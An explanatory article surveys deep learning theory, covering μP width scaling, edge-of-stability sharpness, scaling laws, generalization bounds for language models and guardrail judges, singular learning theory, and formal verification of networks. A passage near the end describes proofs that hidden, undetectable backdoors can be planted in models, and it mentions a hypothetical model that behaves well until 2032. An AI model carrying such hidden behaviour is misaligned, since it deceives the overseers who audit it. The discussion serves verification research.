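*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives the same rules with elementary algebra. For one training example, gradient descent changes the weight from neuron j to neuron i by the activation of j times a number that depends on i but not on j. When the same example passes through the layer again, the layer multiplies each activation by a weight change proportional to that activation, so the n terms these changes add to a neuron's sum all have the same sign.

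In a layer with n inputs, each pre-activation is a sum of n terms, each a weight times an activation. Suppose activations have size 1 and we want training to change each pre-activation by about 1. The changes in the n terms add up without canceling, so each weight must change by about 1/n. The initial weights have size 1/√n, and their n terms have random signs, so they add up to about √n × 1/√n = 1. At a width of 10,000, the initial weights are about 0.01 and the changes about 0.0001. Training therefore changes each weight by only 1% but changes each pre-activation by about its initial size. A fresh random draw of weights of the same size would match the trained weights' magnitudes but would not reproduce this effect.

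The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Yang and colleagues show that a network learns features at any width if, in every layer, both the initial weight matrix and its update have a spectral norm of order √(outputs/inputs), which is 1 for a square layer. Some smaller updates also allow feature learning, but if any of these norms is of a larger order, training becomes unstable as the width grows. Under the scaling that leads to the lazy limit, the update's spectral norm shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the width.

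Beyond the first step on a single example, the argument relies on the assumptions that updates do not cancel the initial weights or one another, that the nonlinear function preserves typical sizes, and that the batch size does not grow with width. Yang and colleagues checked the structure of the updates in MLPs of width 300 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Even with large batches, the updates had an effective rank below 10, out of a possible 300, and stayed aligned with the incoming activations.

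### Transferring settings from small networks to large ones

If μP makes training behave alike at all widths, the best learning rate should not depend on width. *Tensor Programs V* tested this by training MLPs with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between widths 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under the standard scaling but stayed the same under μP.

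The researchers then tuned small transformers and copied the settings, called hyperparameters, to large ones. For the language model BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights. The large model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Training diverged when they copied the settings without using μP. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they tuned a model 168 times smaller, using 7% as much compute as the full training run. The validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, so the settings may not account for the whole difference.

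Some settings transfer poorly, including the strength of regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its data. The right strength depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer helps mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

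The theorems cover less than these experiments. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows, but only for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. Convergence also doesn't establish how wide the small model has to be. If it is so wide that its trained function nearly matches the large model's, there is no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* therefore calls it puzzling that the best settings stabilize at widths where increasing the width still lowers the loss.

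*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) studies these rates. If the small model's loss is within δ of the large model's at every learning rate, then the small model's best learning rate gives the large model a loss at most 2δ above the lowest it reaches at any learning rate. Transfer is fast if this excess loss shrinks faster than δ as the small model widens. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that convergence alone does not ensure fast transfer, and identifies longer training runs as another major challenge.

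### Sharpness settles near 2 divided by the learning rate

The curvature of the loss also changes in a regular way during training. Researchers call the largest curvature in any direction the sharpness. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss near a minimum is λu²/2, where u is the displacement from the minimum, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − ηλ. The size of u therefore grows with each step if λ exceeds 2/η. For example, when η is 0.01, this threshold is 200. At λ = 190, each step multiplies u by −0.9, so it overshoots the minimum but ends up closer, while at λ = 210 the factor is −1.1 and the overshoots grow.

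Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training several architectures on CIFAR-10, computing each gradient from the whole training set. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new value of 2/η.

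Damian and colleagues later explained why the sharpness S hovers around 2/η, as Simon and colleagues recount. When S exceeds 2/η, the weights oscillate with growing amplitude u along the sharpest direction, which adds about Su²/2 to the loss. Since S varies with the other weights, gradient descent also reduces this term by moving toward regions where S is smaller. Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and S rises again.

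The calculation expands the loss to third order. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) uses a similar approximation and supports it with the observation that only one direction is close to the boundary at first. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves the behavior, but for a simple function constructed for the purpose.

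The initial rise in sharpness is less well understood. Theorists have proved it for deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues list a quantitative explanation for realistic networks as an open problem. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the rise happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilize. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds systematic deviations from the usual formula across families of optimizers. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that batch size also affects the sharpness when training uses small random batches.

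### Predictable loss curves

The loss on new data falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power spent on training. If the exponent for data is 0.1, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 1,000 times as much data. Developers use these scaling laws to forecast the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones.

Researchers measured the exponents of neural scaling laws long before anyone could derive them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the first theory that predicts these exponents for modern language models when performance is limited by the amount of data. The theory uses two properties of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens decays with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the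 context gets longer.

A simple argument shows that two such numbers can determine the exponent with which loss falls as data grows. Correlations estimated from D tokens have a sampling error of about 1/√D. If correlations decay as t^(−β) with distance t, they exceed this error only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If a context of length t leaves an excess loss of t^(−γ), the excess loss then falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

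Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions, made without fitted parameters, match measurements on GPT-2 and LLaMA style models for the text collections TinyStories and WikiText. Simon and colleagues count this as progress but write that no framework yet predicts exponents reliably across realistic settings.

We could learn little about rare failures from even a perfect forecast of the average loss. A language model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so it is never negative. The GPT-3 model with transferred settings averaged a loss of 1.98 per token, so at most about 20% of tokens can have a loss of 10 or more, but this bound is too loose to be useful. If a model went wrong on one token in a million, adding 10 to the loss each time, its average loss would rise by only 0.00001. Changing the training seed alone shifted the final loss of the 300-million-weight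 models described earlier by hundreds of times as much.

### Regularities in trained weight matrices

When the weights in a matrix W are independent and random, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are distributed. These eigenvalues are the squares of the factors by which W stretches vectors along its main directions. For a random layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 outputs, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between 0.18 and 2.47 times their average.

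*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) examined a layer of this shape in a small image classifier after training on CIFAR-10. With batches of 1,000 images, the spectrum still looked random. Smaller batches produced heavier tails, meaning more eigenvalues far above the average. With batches of five, the matrix lost much of its rank. The learning rate was inversely proportional to the batch size, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

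Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, model training as a continuous random process and derive weight spectra with power-law tails. In their equations, the squared singular values of the weight matrices move randomly and repel one another. The paper reports quantitative agreement with transformers and MLPs. The shape of the spectrum also correlates with how well a model performs, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) offers a statistical explanation. This correlation could help rank models without test data, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which a model fails.

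Simon and colleagues describe regularities that are easier to derive. When a linear network f(x) = abx trains with very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, because a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b changes at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor. If the weights start at a = 3 and b = 0 and the network learns a slope of 20, they must end at a = 5 and b = 4. ReLU networks and attention layers have similar conserved quantities, although training on random batches gradually changes them.

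Another regularity is neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations to all examples of the same class, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall center, has a cosine of −1/9. Theorists have derived this arrangement for the usual classification loss with a little weight decay.

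### What the results predict

The results fall into three groups by what they predict about a trained network.

| What it predicts | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes | Sizes of activations and updates under μP | Proved as width goes to infinity |
| Magnitudes | Sharpness near 2/η | Measured; derived near the boundary from a third-order expansion |
| Magnitudes | Heavy-tailed weight spectra | Measured; derived in a random model of training |
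| Aggregate loss | Best learning rate transfers across width | Measured up to 6.7 billion weights; convergence proved for deep linear networks |
| Aggregate loss | Power laws in data, size and computing power | Measured; data exponents derived and tested on two text collections |
| Output on a given input | Kernel formula for lazy training | Proved as width goes to infinity, for fixed training data |
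| Output on a given input | Mean-field flow | Derived as width goes to infinity; usually needs a numerical solution |

Only the last two rows are about what a network does with a particular input, and both describe limits that real models may be far from. The results with the best experimental support in large models are about sizes and averages, which many different networks share.

### The case for a theory, and the replies

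In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence: settings that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, hyperparameters that theory can explain, and behavior that recurs across architectures and datasets. They illustrate the last with different image generators that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

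They say they aim to predict average behavior accurately rather than to prove rigorous bounds on the worst case. Many theorists, they write, believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and leave it as an open problem. If it is true, a theorem about the infinite limit describes a large network with an error that shrinks as the network grows. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks a benefit that developers could not get any other way.

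*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. The reviewer argues that the field has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew about, with μP as the main exception, and that engineers could have found μP's rules by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer also sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and even less hope of a rigorous tool for auditing one.

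Days later, the same reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had learned from older work on signals in random networks that μP grew out of a cumulative tradition with confirmed predictions, but still thought the field was far from an established theory of which features networks learn and why they generalize.

The two sides also disagree about how much practitioners use the theory. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds the research, Simon says that developers used μP's transfer method heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people scale models. The reviewer had heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not helped with large language models. Neither Simon nor the reviewer gives data, but the experiments in *Tensor Programs V* show that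 the method can work on models with billions of weights.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* draws a different lesson from the theory's limited application to the largest models, arguing that theorists now understand the learning process well enough to suspect that the missing complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the learner and the data. The success of Cagnetta and colleagues partly supports the commenter, because they derived their exponents from measurements of text rather than of networks.

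There is less disagreement about safety. A reader of the second post said that μP only solves for values that keep activations at a stable size, and doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. The reviewer agreed that μP by itself is not relevant, apart from discouraging people from using lazy networks as their model of real ones. The objection is sound for μP itself, because developers could train one model to refuse harmful requests and another to answer them, with the same width, learning rates and typical activation size in both.

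## Bounds on error beyond the training data

Generalization bounds start from the errors a network makes on its training data, which are more direct evidence about its behavior than the sizes of its weights and activations. With high probability over the random draw of the training data, these bounds limit how much the network's average error on new data from the same source can exceed its average training error.

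### A bound from compressed size

If a classifier is chosen without using the m independent examples it is tested on, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²).

Training breaks this condition. It chooses the network after seeing the data, and with enough candidates, one of them will look good by luck. We therefore need a statement that covers every candidate at once. Before seeing the data, we pick a code that gives each network a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. If C is the length of a network's string, the quantities 2^(−C) then add up to at most 1. We can allow each network a failure probability of δ × 2^(−C), and the probability that the statement fails for any of them is at most δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ × 2^(−C) and solving for t gives

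true error − training error ≤ √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

For a network that compresses to one million bits and is trained on ten million examples, C ln 2 is about 693,000, while ln(1/δ) is only about 3 at 95% confidence. Dividing their sum by 20 million and taking the square root gives about 0.19. If the network makes no training errors, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about 19% of new examples.

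The formula depends on the network's compressed size, not its number of weights. The bound on the gap falls below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 2.9 bits per training example. A network with 100 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, would get a bound of 7.4 from the same ten million examples. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

Testing on fresh examples takes much less data. The C term disappears because the network was chosen without using the test examples, so 44 of them give the same margin of 0.19. The compression bound is therefore mainly useful for explaining why a network generalizes, or when labeled data are too scarce to set any aside.

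### From one network to a distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the code with a probability distribution P over networks, the prior, which we must also choose before seeing the data. They replace the single trained network with a distribution Q that can depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average true error − average training error ≤ √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)],

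where the averages are over networks drawn from Q. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is the logarithm of 1 over that network's prior probability. With a prior probability of 2^(−C) this is C ln 2, so we recover the compression bound, apart from a small logarithmic term.

The general form helps when many networks perform equally well. Suppose one in a billion networks drawn from the prior has low error, and let Q be the prior restricted to those networks. The divergence is then ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, regardless of how many bits it takes to specify any one of them exactly. With ten million examples, the bound on the gap is about 0.0013.

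*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by searching for the Q that minimized the bound. Their network was a three-layer MLP for recognizing handwritten digits. However, the guarantee covered networks drawn at random from Q, not a single network with fixed weights.

### Random labels and the failure of uniform convergence

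*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) undermined older explanations of why networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and standard image classifiers still fitted the training set perfectly. On new images, these classifiers could do no better than chance, which is a 90% error rate with ten classes.

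Older theories explained generalization by the limited capacity of a class of networks, measured for example by the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The experiment rules out any useful bound that depends only on the architecture and the amount of data, because the same bound would have to hold for the network that memorized random labels. A bound that also depends on the individual trained network could still be useful. Memorizing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and with that value of C the compression bound is 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for this network, but a network trained on real labels may compress much further.

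Uniform convergence means that, on nearly every dataset, the observed error and the true error are close for all networks in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter showed that it can fail to explain generalization even when the class contains only the networks that gradient descent finds on real data.

A simplified version of their linear example shows the problem. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label (1 or −1) times 31.6, and a million noise coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the classifier weights equal to the sum of 100 training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds 100,000 to the score for the correct label, and the noise randomly raises or lowers that score by around 10,000, so the classifier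 is almost always right.

Reversing the sign of the noise in the training inputs makes the classifier get all 100 wrong, because its weights contain a copy of each input's original noise, which now contributes about −1,000,000 to the score. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is exactly as likely as the original. Even a class containing only the classifiers that training typically finds will therefore include one with a true error near zero but an error of 100% on a typical dataset. A uniform bound on the difference between these errors can't be much below 1.

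This doesn't contradict the compression bound, which only limits how much worse a classifier does on new data than on the observed data, because the classifier in the example does better on new data. The example suggests why theorists may have to compress a network before they can bound its error. The million noise weights take many bits to describe, but a classifier with all of them set to zero would need very few and would never be wrong. A tight bound on the compressed classifier would give no guarantee about the original.

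*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls the two results "genuinely damning" for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches. That seems right for bounds on whole classes of networks, but too sweeping for bounds based on the size of one compressed network. Another way to avoid the problem is to replace worst-case reasoning with average-case reasoning. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2025) does this to derive a bound that depends on the size of the last layer instead of the total number of weights. The bound improves on a classical one by several orders of magnitude, but it is asymptotic.

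### Bounds for language models

Error bounds are harder to prove for language models because the words in a document depend on one another and because the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct next token a probability near zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats whole documents as the independent examples and caps the loss by mixing each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing over the vocabulary.

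They trained a version of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) in which a random starting point and a much shorter vector determined all the weights. A seed reproduces the random parts, so essentially only the short vector counts toward C. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but the compressed model performed much worse than an ordinary GPT-2. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. For the ordinary model, the bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than the 15.62 bits of random guessing.

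*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example. The proof uses martingales, sequences in which each new term has a known average given the past, so the tokens don't need to be independent. The bound divides the model's compressed size by the number of tokens. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding the weights of a finished model to 2 bits each compressed it enough to give an informative bound. The simple formula then gives a gap in next-token error of about 6 percentage points for LLaMA2-7B and 20 points for LLaMA2-70B. This difference helps explain why the larger model got the worse bound.

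The guarantee averages over the contexts in the dataset, with only the next token redrawn, so it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues answer that the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context, and that an approximation of the quantity they bound correlates at 97.9% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* raises the further objection that these bounds hold for the rounded models and may not hold for the originals.

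| Model | Compression or complexity measure | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2023) | Short vector plus random seed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small (2024) | Rounding after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B (2024) | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B (2024) | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| GPT-2 small (2026) | Sparse features | 14.84 | 15.62 |
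| Gemma-2B (2026) | Sparse features | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The last two rows come from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures a model's complexity by the features active inside it. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, its bound for GPT-2 small became vacuous, at 20.11 bits.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the formula itself. Their models had about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At 3 bits per weight, the description length is about 0.10 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The older formula multiplies the worst-case loss by the square root of half this number, about 0.23. The new one multiplies the worst-case loss by 0.10 and adds smaller terms, including one for how much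 the loss varies. In their illustrative calculation, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token for a model with a training loss of about 2. By comparison, random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to encode a model by recording how its training data was selected, rather than by compressing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed, and a teacher trained on real data selects the batch the student trains on next. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the candidates, so the student's code records only the selections, which take few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. The code is around one bit per weight for students trained at the compute-optimal ratio. With Finzi and colleagues' illustrative numbers, that would reduce the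 gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats.

For models with up to billions of weights, the resulting bounds are tighter than those obtained by assuming that 4-bit rounding loses no accuracy, and they tighten further as the models grow. The bounds apply to the student, not its teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculate only the length of the code because producing it can take prohibitively long.

### Bounds for fine-tuned models

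Fine-tuning needs far fewer bits, because the code only has to describe the change from a base model that everyone already has. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights. They trained a teacher by rewarding correct answers, then trained a student to imitate it using a tiny set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

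The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. As in Hilton's work, the random numbers behind each word choice count as part of the input.

The base model counts as zero bits only if its makers chose it independently of the examples used to compute the bound. This is hard to check for a public model. The general-knowledge questions include MMLU, a test that had been online for years before Qwen3.5 appeared, so Qwen3.5 may have been trained on it.

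In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give the bounds closest to a safety application. They fine-tuned five guardrail models, which classify chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The smallest update to an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers adjusts one number per layer. Each number takes 2 bits and their common scale takes 16, so the whole update takes 80 bits.

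On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labeled examples, the certified error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. An 80-bit update adds only about one percentage point at that sample size, so nearly all of the certified error comes from the judges' mistakes on the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA had a test error 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but its updates took at least 800,000 bits and its bounds were vacuous.

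### Singular learning theory

Compressed size is one way to measure the simplicity of a network. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses the volume of weight settings that fit the data. Its central quantity is the free energy,

F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) P(w) dw,

where n is the number of examples, L(w) is the average loss with weights w, and P is the prior. In Bayesian statistics, a lower free energy means that the model class explains the data better.

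When n is large, most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum L₀. If the share of the prior within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, this region has a share of about n^(−λ), and taking the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n.

The number λ is the learning coefficient. For a bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of about √ε in every direction, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Classical statistics covers this case. In neural networks, many different weights compute the same function, so the minimum is usually not a single point. When the linear network f(x) = abx learns the zero function, its loss is proportional to a²b², which is lowest along the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Here λ is 1/2, whereas the classical value for two weights would be 1. The lines cross at a singularity, which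 gives the theory its name and subtracts a further ln ln n from F.

The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region of weights has a loss 0.001 lower than another's and a learning coefficient 100 higher. Its first term is then smaller by 0.001n, and its second is larger by 100 ln n. Bayesian learning therefore favors the simpler region until n reaches about 1.4 million, and the more accurate one after that. The blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* calls such switches phase transitions and reports that experimenters have observed the predicted ones in toy models. The theory also predicts that the average excess loss on new data is about λ/n, which is the rate at which λ ln n grows with each example.

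All of this concerns Bayesian learning, which averages over every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random start. This gap is the post's biggest stated source of doubt, and commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* debate it at length. A defender of the theory concedes that it doesn't explain why gradient descent generalizes, but expects the Bayesian probabilities of different regions to determine much of where training goes. A critic adds that the theory doesn't show why a neural network's prior favors good solutions.

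Some evidence supports the defender's view. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) finds that common training methods approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, and that networks' priors strongly favor simple functions. But the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, as practical ones do.

The commenters also disagree about overparametrized networks, which have far more weights than training examples. The critic says that a limit of infinite data is the opposite case, and guesses that networks already generalize when n is still too small for λ ln n to exceed the terms the formula drops. The defender replies that physicists use such expansions successfully all the time, and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic would also accept theoretical calculations of particular cases as evidence, and suspects that current methods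 for estimating λ may measure something else.

The critic has a point about the logarithm. As the number of examples n grows from a million to a trillion, ln n only doubles, from 13.8 to 27.6. If λ is much smaller than the number of weights, a neglected term proportional to the number of weights could easily be larger than λ ln n. That doesn't show that such a term matters in practice, and neither commenter gives measurements that would settle the question.

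Hoogland argues in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023) that compression and PAC-Bayes bounds are oversold and that singular learning theory is the most likely route to a real theory of deep learning. One reader replied that a theory should predict nontrivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did this less well than the neural tangent kernel. Hoogland agreed that the post had not yet presented enough evidence.

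### Average error and rare failures

A compression bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, so we can count only dangerous failures as errors. For a million-bit network that never fails on ten million training examples, the bound on the failure probability is 0.19, about 190,000 times one in a million. The bound can't distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails on one input in ten.

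Some of this looseness comes from the square root. When there are no training errors, the bound that Lamb and colleagues use shrinks roughly as C ln 2 divided by m. But guaranteeing an error rate below one in a million would still take about 700 billion examples without a failure for the million-bit network, and about 75 million for an 80-bit update. Testing a network directly on fresh examples would take about three million without a failure, by the rule of three.

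An average error rate also doesn't show which cases go wrong. If fewer than 17% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a judge with a certified error rate of 17% could miss every harmful one. A separate bound on the share of harmful replies missed would avoid this, but it would need enough labeled examples of harmful replies.

The data must also come from the distribution the network will be used on. Lamb and colleagues' certificates can cover jailbreak attempts if the sample includes them, and one of their benchmarks consists of such attempts. But a change in the chatbot, its system prompt or its users' questions requires a new calculation with labeled examples from the new distribution. Nobody could collect those examples in advance for Hilton's hypothetical model, which behaves well until 2032.

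## Formal proofs about one particular network

A formal proof about a network shows that every input in a chosen set, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph, gives an acceptable output. The proof works from the network's weights and the definition of the set, so it needs no sample of data and holds regardless of how likely the inputs are.

### How bound propagation works

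Most verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic, a range is a lowest and a highest value.

In the tent network, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2), and the output is ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂). If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 1/2. So 2h₁ is at most 2, −4h₂ is at most 0, and the output is at most 2. This proof is valid, but the true maximum is 1.

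The bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ both depend on x. When h₁ reaches 1, h₂ is 1/2 and lowers the output to 0, but interval arithmetic ignores this correlation. The simplest example is x − x, which is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1, as if the two copies of x could take different values.

The intervals become looser with each layer. In a random ReLU network with a width of 256 and weight variance 2/n, they widen about ninefold per layer, or about 6,600-fold over four layers, because the calculation allows for all 256 terms of a sum having the same sign. The terms mostly cancel in practice, so the effect of a typical small input change stays about the same size.

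Better verifiers carry formulas in x through the network instead of plain numbers. When a ReLU's input z is between −1/2 and 1/2, its output lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph, and above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. For the tent network this gives h₁ = x and

α(x − 1/2) ≤ h₂ ≤ x/2.

Substituting the lower limit for h₂ shows that 2h₁ − 4h₂ is at most (2 − 4α)x + 2α. With α = 0 this only proves that the output is at most 2, but with α = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the limit is exactly 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like these and tunes them by gradient ascent. Other tools use zonotopes, which express each neuron as a sum of shared terms, so that x − x equals zero.

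If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Each case fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, so the ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation. In the tent network, splitting h₂ gives an output of 2x on one side and 2 − 2x on the other. But 50 undecided neurons can require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

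The number of cases can grow very quickly because verification includes some hard logic problems. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network with one hidden layer can add up such terms for all the clauses and variables. Its output is zero for some input if and only if all the clauses can be satisfied together, so a verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays positive would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

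Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as 3-SAT up to a polynomial factor. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in earlier proofs of this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness even for networks with just one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks of unbounded depth that are only four neurons wide. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that checking bit-level properties of quantized networks, which store numbers in few bits, is PSPACE-hard. Most theorists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

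NP-hardness doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Concluding that no verifier is fast on every network also requires assuming that P ≠ NP, which is an open question. It doesn't require the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time and which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT may not help verifiers much, since translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem far larger.

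Cryptography sets another limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have hidden behavior that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights. According to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), this result assumes that the Continuous Learning with Errors problem is hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some deployed cryptography without naming the algorithms, but breaking one deployed algorithm would not by itself make Continuous Learning with Errors easy. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies statistical undetectability, which doesn't depend on limits to the examiner's computing power.

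This also restricts what verifiers can prove about clean networks of the same kind. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so it would never certify that a network with hidden behavior is free of it. If it often certified clean networks, its verdicts would distinguish them from networks with hidden behavior, which the theorem rules out for any efficient algorithm. An efficient sound verifier must therefore nearly always fail to certify clean networks.

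These results concern the hardest cases, and networks that people actually train may be easier to verify. Verifiers can sometimes handle even formulas designed to be difficult. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

In the annual competition, each verifier gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. This was still true in 2026, when α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

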